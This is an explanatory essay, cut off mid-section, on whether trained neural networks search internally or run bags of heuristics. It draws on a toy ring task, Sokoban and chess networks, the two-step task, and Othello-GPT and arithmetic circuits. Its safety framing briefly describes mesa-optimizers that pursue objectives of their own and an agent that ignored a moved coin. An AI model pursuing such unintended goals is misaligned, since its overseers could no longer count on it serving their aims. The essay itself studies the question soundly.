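# Whether a trained neural network is searching or running heuristics, and whether there is a fact that decides it

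## How the same network can be described as searching or as following rules

A neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another through layers of simple arithmetic. The programmer chooses the form of the arithmetic, and training sets its constants, called weights, by repeatedly making small adjustments to them until the outputs suit the task. After training, the weights stay fixed, but the network computes new intermediate values, called activations, for each input. One complete run from input to output is called a forward pass.

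Someone who can read every weight and activation in a network may still be unable to explain, in terms of the task, how it arrives at its answers. A network that plays chess well might compare possible moves and their consequences within a forward pass, or it might match patterns on the board to moves that tended to work in training. Researchers disagree about which of these happens, and some doubt that the question has an answer that doesn't depend on how one chooses to describe the network.

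### Search, heuristics and answers worked out in advance

Search here means choosing an output by generating candidate actions or plans, evaluating their consequences and keeping the best. A traveller who compares three routes to the airport by their likely duration is searching. A heuristic is a learned rule that maps features of the situation to a response without comparing candidate plans, such as "on weekday mornings, take the train". In ordinary speech a heuristic is a shortcut that sometimes fails, but a heuristic as defined here can be right every time.

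In *Searching for Search*, NicholasKees and janus (2022) give Monte Carlo tree search, in which a program explores many continuations of a game before it picks a move, as an example of search that nearly everyone accepts. People disagree about whether natural selection counts, and about gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights in training. Narrowing many possibilities down to one cannot be sufficient, since an image classifier does that with every photograph and hardly anyone means image classifiers when they talk about internal search.

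Two further terms divide up a description of a system. The model is the part that states what the system knows about its task, and inference is the part that states how the system computes an answer from the model and the input. A street map is a model; tracing a route across it with a finger is inference. *Semantic Communication meets System 2 ML* (2025) draws the same line between what is known and how to reason with it, and adds that deep learning often conflates the two. Older expert systems kept their knowledge base and their reasoning engine in independent modules. In a large language model, on a point of Yoshua Bengio's that *Large Knowledge Model* (2023) reports, the same parameters hold both a world model and an "inference machine". (Both words have wider uses. *Model-Based Deep Learning* (2020), for instance, defines inference as the ability to conclude from evidence and reasoning,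 which covers a quick look-up as well as a long calculation.)

Amortised inference, the last of the basic terms, means learning to output directly the answers that a slower inference process would have computed. The traveller who spent one evening comparing routes, and has taken the best one ever since, has amortised the comparison. *Deep Amortized Inference for Probabilistic Programs* (2016) defines it as using earlier solutions, or other pre-computation, to solve later problems faster. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) applies the idea to a language model that gives a short correct answer, describing the forward pass as a cached approximation of computationally intensive deliberation that took place during training.

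The contrast is easy to put in symbols. A system that optimises directly takes the situation x in front of it and solves

a*(x) = argmin over a of cost(x, a),

and it does so afresh for every x. An amortised system solves a different problem, once, during training:

φ* = argmin over φ of the average loss between f_φ(x) and a good answer for x.

The function f_φ has adjustable weights φ. Once training has set them to φ*, the system outputs f_φ*(x). These formulas simplify the ones in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, a post on the forum LessWrong by a researcher who writes as Beren. *Reinforcement Learning as Iterative and Amortised Inference* (2020) makes the same division for probabilistic methods and uses "iterative" for the kind that starts again at each data point.

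Many real systems mix direct and amortised optimisation. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, used learned guesses to guide its tree search. *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"*, a commentary on Beren's post, proposes treating the two as ends of a spectrum. *Iterative Amortized Inference* describes learned systems that refine their answers step by step, which fit neither end well.

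### One small task and three procedures

In a toy task that makes the contrast exact, six cells numbered 1 to 6 clockwise form a ring. An agent stands in one cell and a goal lies in another. A wall blocks one of the six edges between adjacent cells, so only one direction leads to the goal, and the task is to step in that direction. The agent can be in 6 places, the goal in 5 and the wall in 6, which gives 180 situations. Suppose a trained network receives the three positions as input and gives the right direction in all 180. At least three procedures produce exactly those answers.

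(a) The table lists the correct direction for each of the 180 situations. The procedure is to find the row for the situation and read the direction.

(b) The spreading signal starts with the value 1 in the goal's cell and 0 in every other cell. At each update it spreads one cell further across the open edges and halves. The agent then steps towards the neighbour with the stronger signal, treating the signal across a blocked edge as 0. Four updates are always enough, because the longest possible route has five steps and the agent's neighbour on that route is four cells from the goal.

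(c) The geometric rule. Go clockwise, unless the blocked edge lies clockwise between the agent and the goal; in that case go anticlockwise.

Take the situation with the agent in cell 2, the goal in cell 4 and the wall between cells 3 and 4. The table has a row for this combination, and the entry is "anticlockwise". The geometric rule looks at the clockwise stretch from 2 to 4, finds the wall on it and also gives "anticlockwise". The signal takes longer:

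| After update | Cell 1 | Cell 2 (agent) | Cell 3 | Cell 4 (goal) | Cell 5 | Cell 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

The agent's neighbours are cell 1, with 1/8, and cell 3, with 0. It steps anticlockwise to cell 1, although the goal is only two cells away in the other direction.

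By the definitions above, the table and the geometric rule are heuristics, because neither compares candidate steps. The spreading signal comes much closer to search. It compares two candidate steps, each with a number that reflects how far the step would leave the agent from the goal, and picks the one with the larger number. A strict reader could still object that the procedure never writes out a plan. Amortisation also has an exact counterpart here, since someone could produce the table by running the spreading signal 180 times and writing down the results. Reading an entry would then involve no search, even though a search produced it.

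The same question can be answered by several procedures. In *On the Forms of Mental Representation*, Herbert Simon gave three ways to determine whether two lines in a figure cross: prove a theorem, solve a pair of simultaneous equations, or draw the figure and look.

### Where the model ends and the inference begins

The difficulty so far is that different algorithms give the same answers. A further difficulty arises within a single algorithm. Suppose a hypothetical network has four main layers, each of which carries out one update of the spreading signal. Each layer holds six numbers, one per cell, and some helper units do the halving and check for the wall. What information is stored in this network, and what does it compute?

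In one description, the network has a small model, which contains the layout of the ring and the positions of the wall and the goal. The inference is then long, with four rounds of spreading followed by a comparison. Another description treats each of the 24 numbers as a separate learned response. For example, the number for cell 6 in the second layer detects whether the goal lies within two open steps of cell 6, and its strength shows how near the goal is. The model is then 24 detectors plus a rule that converts their readings into a direction, and the inference is trivial because it evaluates each item once, in order. Both descriptions are consistent with every weight and activation, and they differ only in how they divide the computation into parts with roles.

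The same network can be described as a simple model with complex inference or as a complex model with trivial inference. This is the model–inference ambiguity. The weights determine what the network computes, but not which part of the computation counts as "model" and which as "inference".

The ambiguity is not peculiar to toy examples. Hershey, Le Roux and Weninger (2014), in *Deep Unfolding*, derived it for a standard class of networks. They began with a Markov random field, a probabilistic model that states how strongly each pair of variables tends to agree. Exact inference in such a model is usually intractable, so practitioners use approximations such as the mean-field method: hold a provisional probability for each hidden variable, recompute all of them from one another and from the observed data, and repeat. For variables with two values, one round of recomputation is

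μₖ = logistic(A μₖ₋₁ + b + C v),

where μₖ is the list of probabilities after round k, v is the observed data, A, b and C come from the model, and the logistic function squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1. This is also the formula for one layer of a conventional sigmoid network (with the small difference that the data feed into every layer, which is easily removed). Ten rounds of inference, laid end to end, are a ten-layer network.

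Hershey and his co-authors concluded that a given conventional network may be interpretable as a single pass of approximate inference through a large layered model with the same structure as the network or, "in some cases", as a longer run of inference in a more compact model.

If every layer of a network has the same weights, the network can be described exactly as repeating one step of inference. Hershey and colleagues deliberately let the weights differ from layer to layer, which makes the network more powerful and includes the original procedure as a special case. The more the weights differ, the more exceptions that description needs. Describing layers as rounds of inference does not change an existing network, but it helped them design new ones, because they could substitute another inference method and get a different network. In their speech-enhancement experiments, a network built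 this way from a model of how sounds add together was competitive with conventional networks while using a tenth of the parameters.

Psychologists met a related problem decades earlier, in a dispute over whether people store mental images as something like pictures or as lists of propositions. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that nobody can assess a claim about a representation without also specifying the processes that operate on it. His proof runs as follows. Let f translate each picture-like state into a propositional state, one to one. If a process T transforms pictures, then the process

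T* = f ∘ T ∘ f⁻¹

Suppose one system applies an operation T to images. A second system can mimic it using propositions by translating each proposition back into an image, applying T, and translating the result into a proposition. With suitable changes to how information enters and how responses leave, the two systems behave identically, and if the mimic runs fast enough, even their reaction times match. Anderson's example was the recognition of tilted letters. One system rotates a grid of dots a little at a time, while the other stores a list of line segments and changes an angle in the list by the same small amounts. The second system does this without translating to and from the grid, so a mimic can be simple even when the general method for constructing one is roundabout.

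Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that the theorem does not support Anderson's conclusions. Among the fallacies he listed were the claim that behavioural data cannot distinguish the rival models and the assumption that an invertible function connects their states. Anderson's argument clearly depends heavily on that assumption. In the ring, nobody can recover the full situation from the geometric rule's single yes or no, so no translation of Anderson's kind can turn that answer into the signal's six numbers. Anderson himself allowed that decisive physiological data could settle the matter, though he thought such data unlikely. Researchers who study networks have the full physiology, and they can change activations to try to tell the table, the signal and the rule apart. The two descriptions of the four-layer network are harder to tell apart, because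 there is only one mechanism to experiment on.

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) ties the word "model" to something measurable. It splits the network's function into an earlier and a later part and examines the activations between them. Roughly, those activations contain a world model if a simple function, such as a linear one, can read the state of the world off them. Further conditions exclude trivial cases, such as a state that the same kind of function could already read off the raw input. By this standard, a table that perfectly predicts tic-tac-toe boards from the list of moves need not contain a world model, even though it contains a lot of knowledge about the game.

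Li and colleagues' definition makes part of the dispute testable, but it requires deciding beforehand which functions count as simple. Meeting the definition also doesn't show that a network is searching, because the network isn't required to simulate the results of actions. A network trained on a board game can represent the board and still choose its moves by heuristics. Li and colleagues cite a network trained on Othello, in which investigators found an internal model of the board alongside a variety of brittle heuristics.

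### What it does, how it does it, and what it would do next

Discussions of search often conflate three questions: which output the network gives for each input, what algorithm it uses to produce that output, and what it would do in situations unlike those in its training. In the ring, the table, the signal and the rule produce the same outputs by different algorithms. They also differ in new situations. If the wall is removed and the agent starts in cell 2 with the goal in cell 1, the table has no row for this case. The signal is stronger in cell 1 than in cell 3, so an agent following it goes anticlockwise and arrives in one step. Under the geometric rule, the agent goes clockwise because no blocked edge is in the way, and takes five steps.

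A network's algorithm does not always determine its behaviour, and its behaviour does not always reveal its algorithm. Beren's post does connect the two, arguing that a direct optimiser with enough computing time can depart arbitrarily far from its earlier behaviour, whereas an amortised system can go only as far as its learned function generalises. A tree-searching chess program needs just the rules and a great deal of computation, while an amortised player would have to see millions of games. But a network that implements the spreading signal on all 180 training situations might still respond erratically to an input with no wall, because training never shaped its weights for that input.

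A failure in a new situation also doesn't reveal whether a network is searching or following rules. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes an experiment in which an agent learned to collect a coin at the end of a video-game level. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end of the level. A search aimed at the wrong target would produce that behaviour, and so would a simple rule to move towards the end of the level.

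The question has attracted attention in AI safety mainly because of mesa-optimizers, which are trained systems that optimize for an objective of their own. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) defined them in terms of internal search. They might pursue something other than what their designers intended. The question also matters for a more hopeful proposal called retargeting, which would change the goal of an internal search process while keeping its competence. Retargeting seems to require that the network contain such a process.

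Researchers have taken three main positions. Some hold that internal search is a real mechanism, which a network either contains or lacks however it is described. Others hold that trained networks run large collections of heuristics, and that people who describe them as searching mistake competent behaviour for deliberation. A third group holds that the answer depends on the decomposition, which is how someone divides the network's computation into parts and assigns them roles, so "it searches" can be true under one decomposition and false under another.

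## The case that internal search is a real mechanism

A realist about internal search treats "this network searches" as a claim about working parts, like "this car has a clutch." For the claim to be true, the network must have parts that represent options, predict their outcomes, score those predictions and pass the highest-scoring option to the output. An investigator who can read the activations should be able to find these parts and use the claim to predict how changing one would alter the network's choice.

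The usual starting point is *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which argues that whether a system is an optimizer depends on the algorithm it physically implements, not on its input-output behaviour. The paper's example is a bottle cap, which reliably keeps water in the bottle but runs no optimization algorithm; its designer did the optimizing. Behaviour is a poor criterion because any object can be described as maximising something, whatever is going on inside it. A brick, for example, perfectly maximises an objective that awards 1 for doing whatever the brick does and 0 for anything else.

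In 2019 the only available examples were systems with search built in, such as TreeQN, a game-playing network designed to run a tree search over its own representation of future states. Hubinger and colleagues argued that training might find a similar algorithm without anyone designing it in. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, believe they have found one in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player must push boxes onto targets and cannot pull them. Certain activations, which they call path channels, mark the direction in which a box will leave each square. The weights that extend these paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets encode part of how a move changes the board. Negative activations at obstacles travel back along a path and erase it. When two routes compete for the same box, the stronger one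 suppresses the weaker, and when the researchers cut the connections behind that suppression, both routes stayed active. They conclude that mesa-optimizers exist that act in an environment rather than only calculate.

### Four definitions and what each lets in

Realists agree that search has parts, but they disagree about which parts are essential.

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that internally searches a space of possible outputs, policies, plans or strategies for elements that score high on an objective function it explicitly represents. The space can hold almost anything. Planning algorithms qualify, and so do the learning algorithms that train networks, because they search through possible weights. Requiring an explicit objective is much more restrictive. A system that reliably picks good plans falls outside the definition if no part of it encodes what makes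 a plan good.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, define planning in a way that can be tested on a "model-free" agent, one whose designers gave it no explicit simulator of its world. Earlier definitions in reinforcement learning (training by reward) assumed such a simulator. Under the new definition, an agent plans if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them in what it does. How it makes the predictions doesn't matter. The definition leaves out "background planning", in which an agent consults a model during training to improve its later responses, and so excludes amortised systems that did all their comparing in advance. It also excludes a network that searches for a good plan and then ignores the result, which Hubinger and colleagues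 would include.

A different worry led the alignment researcher johnswentworth to his definition in *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022). He had noticed that many people pictured search as "babble and prune", which means producing complete candidates, discarding the bad ones and repeating. Someone planning a trip to the grocery store hardly ever does this. Shops are everywhere and free time is scarce, so the planner first finds a gap in the calendar and then picks a nearby shop. Even A*, a standard route-finding algorithm, gets from Los Angeles to Seattle by building routes to intermediate places instead of listing whole routes. It decides which routes to extend using an estimate of the remaining distance, which comes from solving an easier problem with no obstacles, where the shortest route is a straight line.

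johnswentworth therefore defines general-purpose search by what goes in and what comes out. It takes a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. Such a process is retargetable, since it will accept a different goal, and it can call itself on smaller problems, such as getting from Los Angeles to Sacramento. Rules of thumb have a place inside it. Straight-line distance helps on nearly any road trip, whatever the destination, so a search can keep that rule when its goal changes. If this is right, finding heuristics in a network is not in itself evidence against search.

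But a definition by inputs and outputs supports the realist less than it seems to, because a large enough table could satisfy it. The 180-row table for the ring of six cells accepts any goal cell, and it could list whole routes as easily as first steps. In a comment on the post, Oliver Sourbut made the related objection that matrix inversion can solve any least-squares line-fitting problem without considering alternatives. He would reserve "search" for procedures that weigh proposals. The recursive part of the account is more useful to a realist, because a process that calls itself has a particular internal structure.

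In *Selection vs Control* (2019), Abram Demski objected that people use "optimizer" for two different things. A selection process can construct any option in its space and get direct feedback on it, and only the final output counts. A typical example is an algorithm that tries one set of weights after another to improve a score. A control process gets a single attempt. A heat-seeking missile steers using its sensors, and it cannot take back a turn or try the other paths it might have flown. Thermostats are also controllers, and Demski regards plants as very complex thermostats. A missile might track its target with a simple model of the world and still steer by a formula. A chess program does both selection and control, because it plays a real game in which every move counts and chooses each move by selecting among simulated continuations.

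Demski read Hubinger and colleagues' definition as covering selection but not control. He thought this choice questionable because a powerful controller without internal search could also be severely misaligned.

The definitions classify some familiar cases as follows. Some of these classifications come from the people who proposed the definitions, and the others apply their wording to cases they did not discuss.

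| Case | Optimizer | Planning | General-purpose search | Selection or control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | No | No | No | Neither, in any useful sense |
| Thermostat | No | No | No | Control |
| Missile that steers by a formula | No | No | No | Control |
| Least squares by matrix inversion | No | No | Arguably yes | Not selection |
| Gradient descent on weights | Yes | No, its output is not a plan of action | Unclear | Selection |
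| A* on a road map | Yes | Yes, if something acts on the route | Yes | Selection |
| Tree-searching chess program | Yes | Yes | Doubtful, if winning is the only goal it accepts | Both |

### Cases that strain every definition

Gradient descent is a borderline case of search, though two of the four definitions include it. It holds one candidate, calculates which small change would improve it, and makes that change. It never compares two finished candidates, so it only loosely fits the idea of generating candidates and keeping the best. The same doubt arises about optimization inside a network. In 2023, von Oswald and others argued that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, perform linear regression on examples in their input and so optimize an objective internally. Taufeeque and colleagues reply that this is not agentic behaviour. The two groups could agree completely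 about the mechanism and still disagree about whether it counts as search.

Constraint propagation is harder to classify. A sudoku solver can cross out impossible digits until each empty cell has only one left. It finds one grid among an enormous number by examining constraints, without testing any candidate grids. NicholasKees and janus, whose post on the difficulty of defining search came up earlier, think people often work this way when there are too many possible solutions to survey. For example, a chess player may look for threats before moves, because any successful plan will have to deal with them.

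They also point out that a search may take place among abstractions. Chess masters remember positions as groups of pieces, and their advantage over novices disappears when the pieces are placed at random. A network that represented positions in a similar way might weigh "attack the king" against "exchange queens" in an internal code unlike a list of moves. An investigator who looked only for lists of moves might wrongly conclude that the network doesn't search.

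This observation is useful to realists, but if they blame every failed investigation on an unfamiliar code, their claim no longer rules anything out. They can avoid this by naming the representation they expect before looking for it. Bush and colleagues did so. One of their hypotheses was that the agent stores its coming actions as a simple sequence, and they rejected it when their probes found little sign of such a sequence.

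### What separates a search from a table

Realists answer the model–inference ambiguity by first pointing to the differences between a table of answers and a search that produces the same answers. These differences are clear in the ring.

A network that spreads a signal has different intermediate states from a table. In the earlier example, the agent is in cell 2, the goal is in cell 4, and a wall between cells 3 and 4 forces the agent to go the long way round. Suppose an experimenter holds the signal in cell 6 at zero throughout. Cell 1 then never receives a signal, so the agent has no reason to step there, even though cell 6 is two steps away from the agent. Someone who believes that the network spreads a signal can predict this before running the experiment. A table has no quantity that corresponds to the signal in cell 6 halfway through the computation.

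The table and the signal also respond differently to the amount of computation. The table gives the right answer at once, while the signal improves with each update. With no updates, the signal gives the right direction in the 60 situations where the open route to the goal is a single step. One update raises the number to 108, two to 144, three to 168 and four to all 180. At every stage, the failures are the situations with the longest routes. The gap between the table and the signal widens as the task grows. For a ring of n cells, the table needs n²(n − 1) rows and the signal needs n − 2 rounds of the same update, which for 20 cells is 7,600 rows and 18 rounds.

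The update rule therefore generalises to a ring of any size if it runs for long enough, whereas the old table has no rows for the cells a larger ring adds. In a trained network, such generalisation is only a presumption.

Some of these measures are stronger evidence than others. Bush and colleagues report that their Sokoban agent solves more of the difficult levels when it has to stand still for a few steps first. Extra time would be expected to help a search, but it might also help a set of heuristics that gradually corrects its first guess. Success in new situations can come from a good general rule instead of search, such as the geometric rule for the ring, which works for rings of any size. Evidence about intermediate states is the most informative because it concerns the mechanism directly.

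All this distinguishes a search from a table, but not the two descriptions of the four-layer network, because both predict the same results from every intervention. Here the realist has to argue that relabelling the network doesn't change its structure. Someone who calls the network's 24 numbers "detectors" must still report that each one is computed from neighbouring cells in the previous layer, across open edges only, and that the output compares two of them. If "search" is the name of that pattern, the pattern is there under either description. The argument depends on that condition, but some of the words in the definitions, such as "objective" and "evaluate", seem to name the role a part plays. The realist's opponents question whether the wiring alone fixes that role.

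### Vague edges

A realist has to concede that nobody has drawn a sharp boundary around search. Demski tried several ways to sharpen his own distinction between selection and control, and found counterexamples to each. Perfect feedback doesn't define selection, because a chess program only estimates how good a position is, and a thermostat with a perfect thermometer is still a controller. He came closer by proposing that only the end result matters in selection, while every outcome along the way matters in control, but this would classify natural selection as control. He ended by wondering whether selection and control are two kinds of analysis rather than two kinds of object. However, he also noted that calling something a selection process implies a great deal about what happens inside it, which is all a realist needs, whereas control is defined from outside.

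Hubinger and colleagues worry about optimization towards a coherent but unsafe goal, but they concede in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient for that. Rubi Hudson's *Searching for Searching for Search* (2024) treats search and heuristics as the ends of a spectrum, and suggests that heuristics may accumulate during training into better and better approximations of search. If so, there may be no particular moment at which a network starts to search.

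Even the Sokoban network does not explicitly represent everything it optimizes for. Its training reward included a penalty of 0.1 for every step, but Taufeeque and colleagues found that its activations do not assign lower values to longer paths. The network tends to take the shorter path because that path usually connects box and target first, while the longer one is still growing. Taufeeque and colleagues still call the network a mesa-optimizer, but someone who requires an explicitly represented objective could reasonably disagree.

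None of this shows that there is no fact about whether a network searches. Some men are certainly bald, even though no exact number of hairs separates them from the rest. Likewise, Monte Carlo tree search is clearly search and reading a row from a table clearly isn't, however many systems lie between them. If the difference is one of degree, a network's place on the scale is still a fact about it. Disagreement over definitions is also a weaker objection than it looks, because the Sokoban network does the same thing whichever definition one prefers. It does mean that the claim "it searches" is incomplete until the speaker says which parts of search it implies. To refute the realist, a critic would need a case that is far from borderline, with the definition fixed and the whole mechanism known, in which two equally good ways of dividing up the computation still gave opposite answers.

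## The case that trained networks run heuristics

People who believe that networks run heuristics picture a very large collection of small learned rules. Each rule responds to some feature of the situation and pushes the output, or the rules in later layers, a little in one direction. Such a network can deal with a new situation by combining old rules in a new way. A table with one row per situation could not do this, so the realist can easily reject it as an account of a good chess network, which often meets positions for the first time. A network of rules might choose a knight move that wins the queen two turns later because its rules about forks, undefended pieces and exposed kings all favour that move. This looks like planning to an observer, though no part of the network compared two plans.

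Researchers call such a collection a bag of heuristics. The strongest form of the bag-of-heuristics hypothesis is that deep networks contain and need only heuristics, and become more capable by learning more of them and more ways to combine them. Its defenders can argue that search requires too much computation for one forward pass, that a network can learn to produce the same answers as a search without learning to search, and that several networks turned out to consist largely of heuristics when researchers examined their internal workings.

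### What one forward pass can afford

Planning programs usually have to branch and to repeat a step many times. In a postscript to *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, Beren Millidge points out that a standard network has a forward pass of fixed length, with no loops and no support for branching. He infers that it would be hard for a powerful search to form inside one. He is uncertain about this, and thinks larger networks or new designs could make it easier.

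Chess illustrates the difficulty. A position has roughly 30 legal moves, so there are about 810,000 continuations four moves deep, counting each player's turn as a move, and about 729 million six moves deep. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained chess networks with up to 270 million parameters in 16 layers, which is less than one parameter per six-move continuation. Depth is also a limit, because if each layer updated the spreading signal once, 16 layers would be too few for a ring of 20 cells.

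These limits count against a long or exhaustive search but still allow a narrow one. Good chess programs ignore most branches, and the ring network finishes its computation in four layers. One of Millidge's readers objected that nobody knows which architectures a direct optimiser requires, given how many functions a network without loops can compute. Some networks are also less constrained, because they can reuse their earlier results. The Sokoban network is recurrent, so it feeds its activations back in as inputs, and a language model can read the text it has already written.

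### Learning a searcher's answers

Amortisation lets a network avoid the computation that search requires. Millidge argues that, with unlimited computing power, a direct optimiser would find the best solution to the problem in front of it, whereas an amortised optimiser would arrive at the best possible estimate of what the solutions in its training data look like. His example is asking a language model for a textbook from 2100 that solves some open problem. The training data contain no such book, so a better-trained model would produce a better imitation of present-day people speculating about the solution.

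Millidge classes nearly all of modern machine learning as amortised, including agents that learn from reward without a built-in planner. Reward shapes such an agent during training. Afterwards, on his account, the agent repeats and generalises the behaviour that earned reward, rather than working out what would earn it.

Ruoss and colleagues tested how far this can go in chess. They took 10 million games from the chess website Lichess and gave Stockfish 16, a leading chess program that relies on search, 50 milliseconds to estimate the chance of winning for each legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion estimates and would have taken one machine about 8,900 days. They then trained networks to predict the estimate from the position and the move alone. They also held a tournament between these networks and other programs, including AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself,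 and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same method. Both programs normally combine tree search with a policy network, which outputs preferences among moves directly. The tournament also included their policy networks without search.

| Player | Tree search during play | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest network of Ruoss and colleagues | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
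| AlphaZero, policy network alone | No | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations per move | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy network alone | No | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, 400 simulations per move | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per legal move | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

In fast games against people on Lichess, the network was rated 2895, which is grandmaster level. Against other programs there, its rating was 2299, well below the 2713 of the Stockfish version used to train it. Memorization doesn't explain its success, since only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in the training data.

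At each turn, a short program outside the network gives it every legal move, collects the predicted values and plays the move with the highest. By the definition used here, that is a search one move deep. Ruoss and colleagues call their player searchless because nothing outside the network looks any further ahead. Leela's newer policy network works without such a program. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that this 15-layer network plays at grandmaster level by choosing its move in a single forward pass. The paper also reports that the network won all five games against a player rated above 2100, which by itself would not show grandmaster strength. Leela's training relied on tree search, so here too many of the answers came from a search done in advance.

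These results show that a network can play strongly without a search program around it, but not how it chooses its moves. Ruoss and colleagues conclude that a transformer can absorb an approximate version of Stockfish's search-based algorithm, and *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), which presents a similar player, also describes their work as distilling a search-based algorithm. But the training rewarded only agreement with Stockfish's estimates, which a network could reach by searching in some compressed form or by recognising patterns. AlphaZero and Leela gain a lot of strength from 400 simulations, which suggests that their policy networks are not already doing the equivalent work internally. Researchers who looked inside Leela's network found signs of look-ahead, along with heuristics that can override it.

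### Habits that pass a test for planning

Behavioural neuroscientists have studied this problem for longer. They distinguish model-based behaviour, in which an animal predicts where its actions will lead, from model-free behaviour, in which it repeats actions that were rewarded. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) used simulated agents to examine the two-step task, a popular test for telling the two apart.

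In their simplified version, the agent chooses between actions A and B. Action A leads to state a on 80% of trials and to state b on the rest, while B does the reverse. One state gives a reward on 80% of visits and the other on 20%, and these probabilities swap every 50 trials. Suppose the agent chooses A, lands in b, the less likely result, and receives a reward. A planner tends to switch to B, because b seems worth returning to and B usually leads there. An agent with a simple habit repeats A because A was just rewarded. To detect planning, experimenters therefore check whether reward makes a subject more likely to repeat its choice after a common transition and less likely after a rare one.

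Akam and colleagues then built an agent that follows four fixed rules. It chooses A after a reward in state a or a failure in state b, and B after a reward in state b or a failure in state a. The table shows what each agent tends to do after choosing A.

| Result of choosing A | Simple habit | Planner | Four fixed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| State a, reward | A again | A again | A again |
| State a, no reward | Switch to B | Switch to B | Switch to B |
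| State b, reward | A again | Switch to B | Switch to B |
| State b, no reward | Switch to B | A again | A again |

The rule-following agent matches the planner in every row, although it never predicts where an action will lead. It learned its rules by ordinary model-free training. An experimenter can still tell the two apart by looking several trials back, because only the latest trial affects the rule-following agent's choice, while earlier trials also affect the planner's.

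Another of Akam and colleagues' agents uses a better set of habits and also passes that check. It keeps a running estimate of which state currently gives more reward, and has a fixed response to each possibility. Its choices look like the planner's even over many trials. When the researchers tuned each agent for maximum reward, this one did about as well as the planner, which won on 64.9% of trials, compared with 59.4% for a simple habit. They could tell this agent from the planner by fitting mathematical models to the choices, but they had ten sessions of 10,000 simulated trials each, while people who take the original test complete about 200 trials.

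Akam and colleagues did not conclude that people's apparent planning on the test is habit. Participants usually know how the task works and have little practice, which makes real planning more likely. The worry applies mainly to animals, which train for long enough to discover such regularities. Neural networks are similar, since they often train on millions of examples. The original task also gave subjects little reason to plan. The planner and the simple habit were rewarded almost equally often, at 55.7% and 55.8%, and simulations in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* also showed no benefit from planning.

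A change to the task can defeat these habits. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* used a task that occasionally reversed which action usually led to which state. The place where the last reward appeared then no longer indicates the right action, but a planner can learn the new arrangement. A fixed set of responses could still solve the altered task in principle, though Akam and colleagues, who had suggested the change, noted that the responses would have to depend on more complicated combinations of past rewards and transitions. A behavioural test can thus rule out a given set of habits, and each harder test leaves only larger, less plausible sets. It can't rule out habits in general, and Akam and colleagues suggested that experimenters might also need neural data.

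### The rules inside two networks

Othello-GPT is a small transformer with eight layers and 25 million parameters. It was trained on lists of random legal moves in Othello to predict which moves are legal next. In this board game, a player captures a line of enemy pieces by enclosing it at both ends. The network contains an internal model of the board, and in 2024 a group of interpretability researchers tried to find out how it computes this model and uses it to predict legal moves.

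Researchers found many narrow rules in the network. One neuron (a single unit within a layer) becomes active when a player has just moved to square A4 and there are already pieces on B4 and C4. It pushes the network's record of B4, C4 and D4 towards "belongs to the opponent". The rule doesn't apply to the same arrangement elsewhere on the board. It is sometimes wrong because it doesn't depend on whose pieces are on B4 and C4, and later layers have to correct the error.

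The step from board to legal moves looked similar. A total of 1,036 patterns of pieces can make a move legal. The researchers found neurons in just three of the later layers that detect 75.2% of these patterns almost perfectly. When they switched off pattern neurons in the middle layers, the probability of the corresponding move fell by an average of 1.5%, with hardly any effect on other moves. An effect this small is what one would expect if many rules contribute to each prediction. The researchers could not exclude a single compact algorithm running alongside the rules, and they called the bag of heuristics their best guess.

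Arithmetic is a harder test for the hypothesis, because schoolchildren learn a short procedure for addition that works for every pair of numbers. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four language models released between 2021 and 2024, mainly Llama3-8B, as they completed prompts such as "226 − 68 =" without writing out intermediate steps. They found the parts of the model that affect the answer by activation patching, which replaces one component's activation with its value from a different sum. Those parts alone accounted for 96% of the model's performance by their measure. In each of the later layers, about 200 neurons, roughly 1.5% of that layer's neurons, were enough for each operation.

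Most of these neurons respond to a simple numerical pattern. One is active in subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the score of every number in that range. Others respond to features such as an even first number. No single neuron settles the answer, but their votes overlap. If one neuron favoured 150 to 180, another favoured 140 to 165 and a third favoured numbers ending in 8, only 158 would have all three votes, and 158 is the correct answer to the sum above. (This trio is an invented illustration of how the votes combine.)

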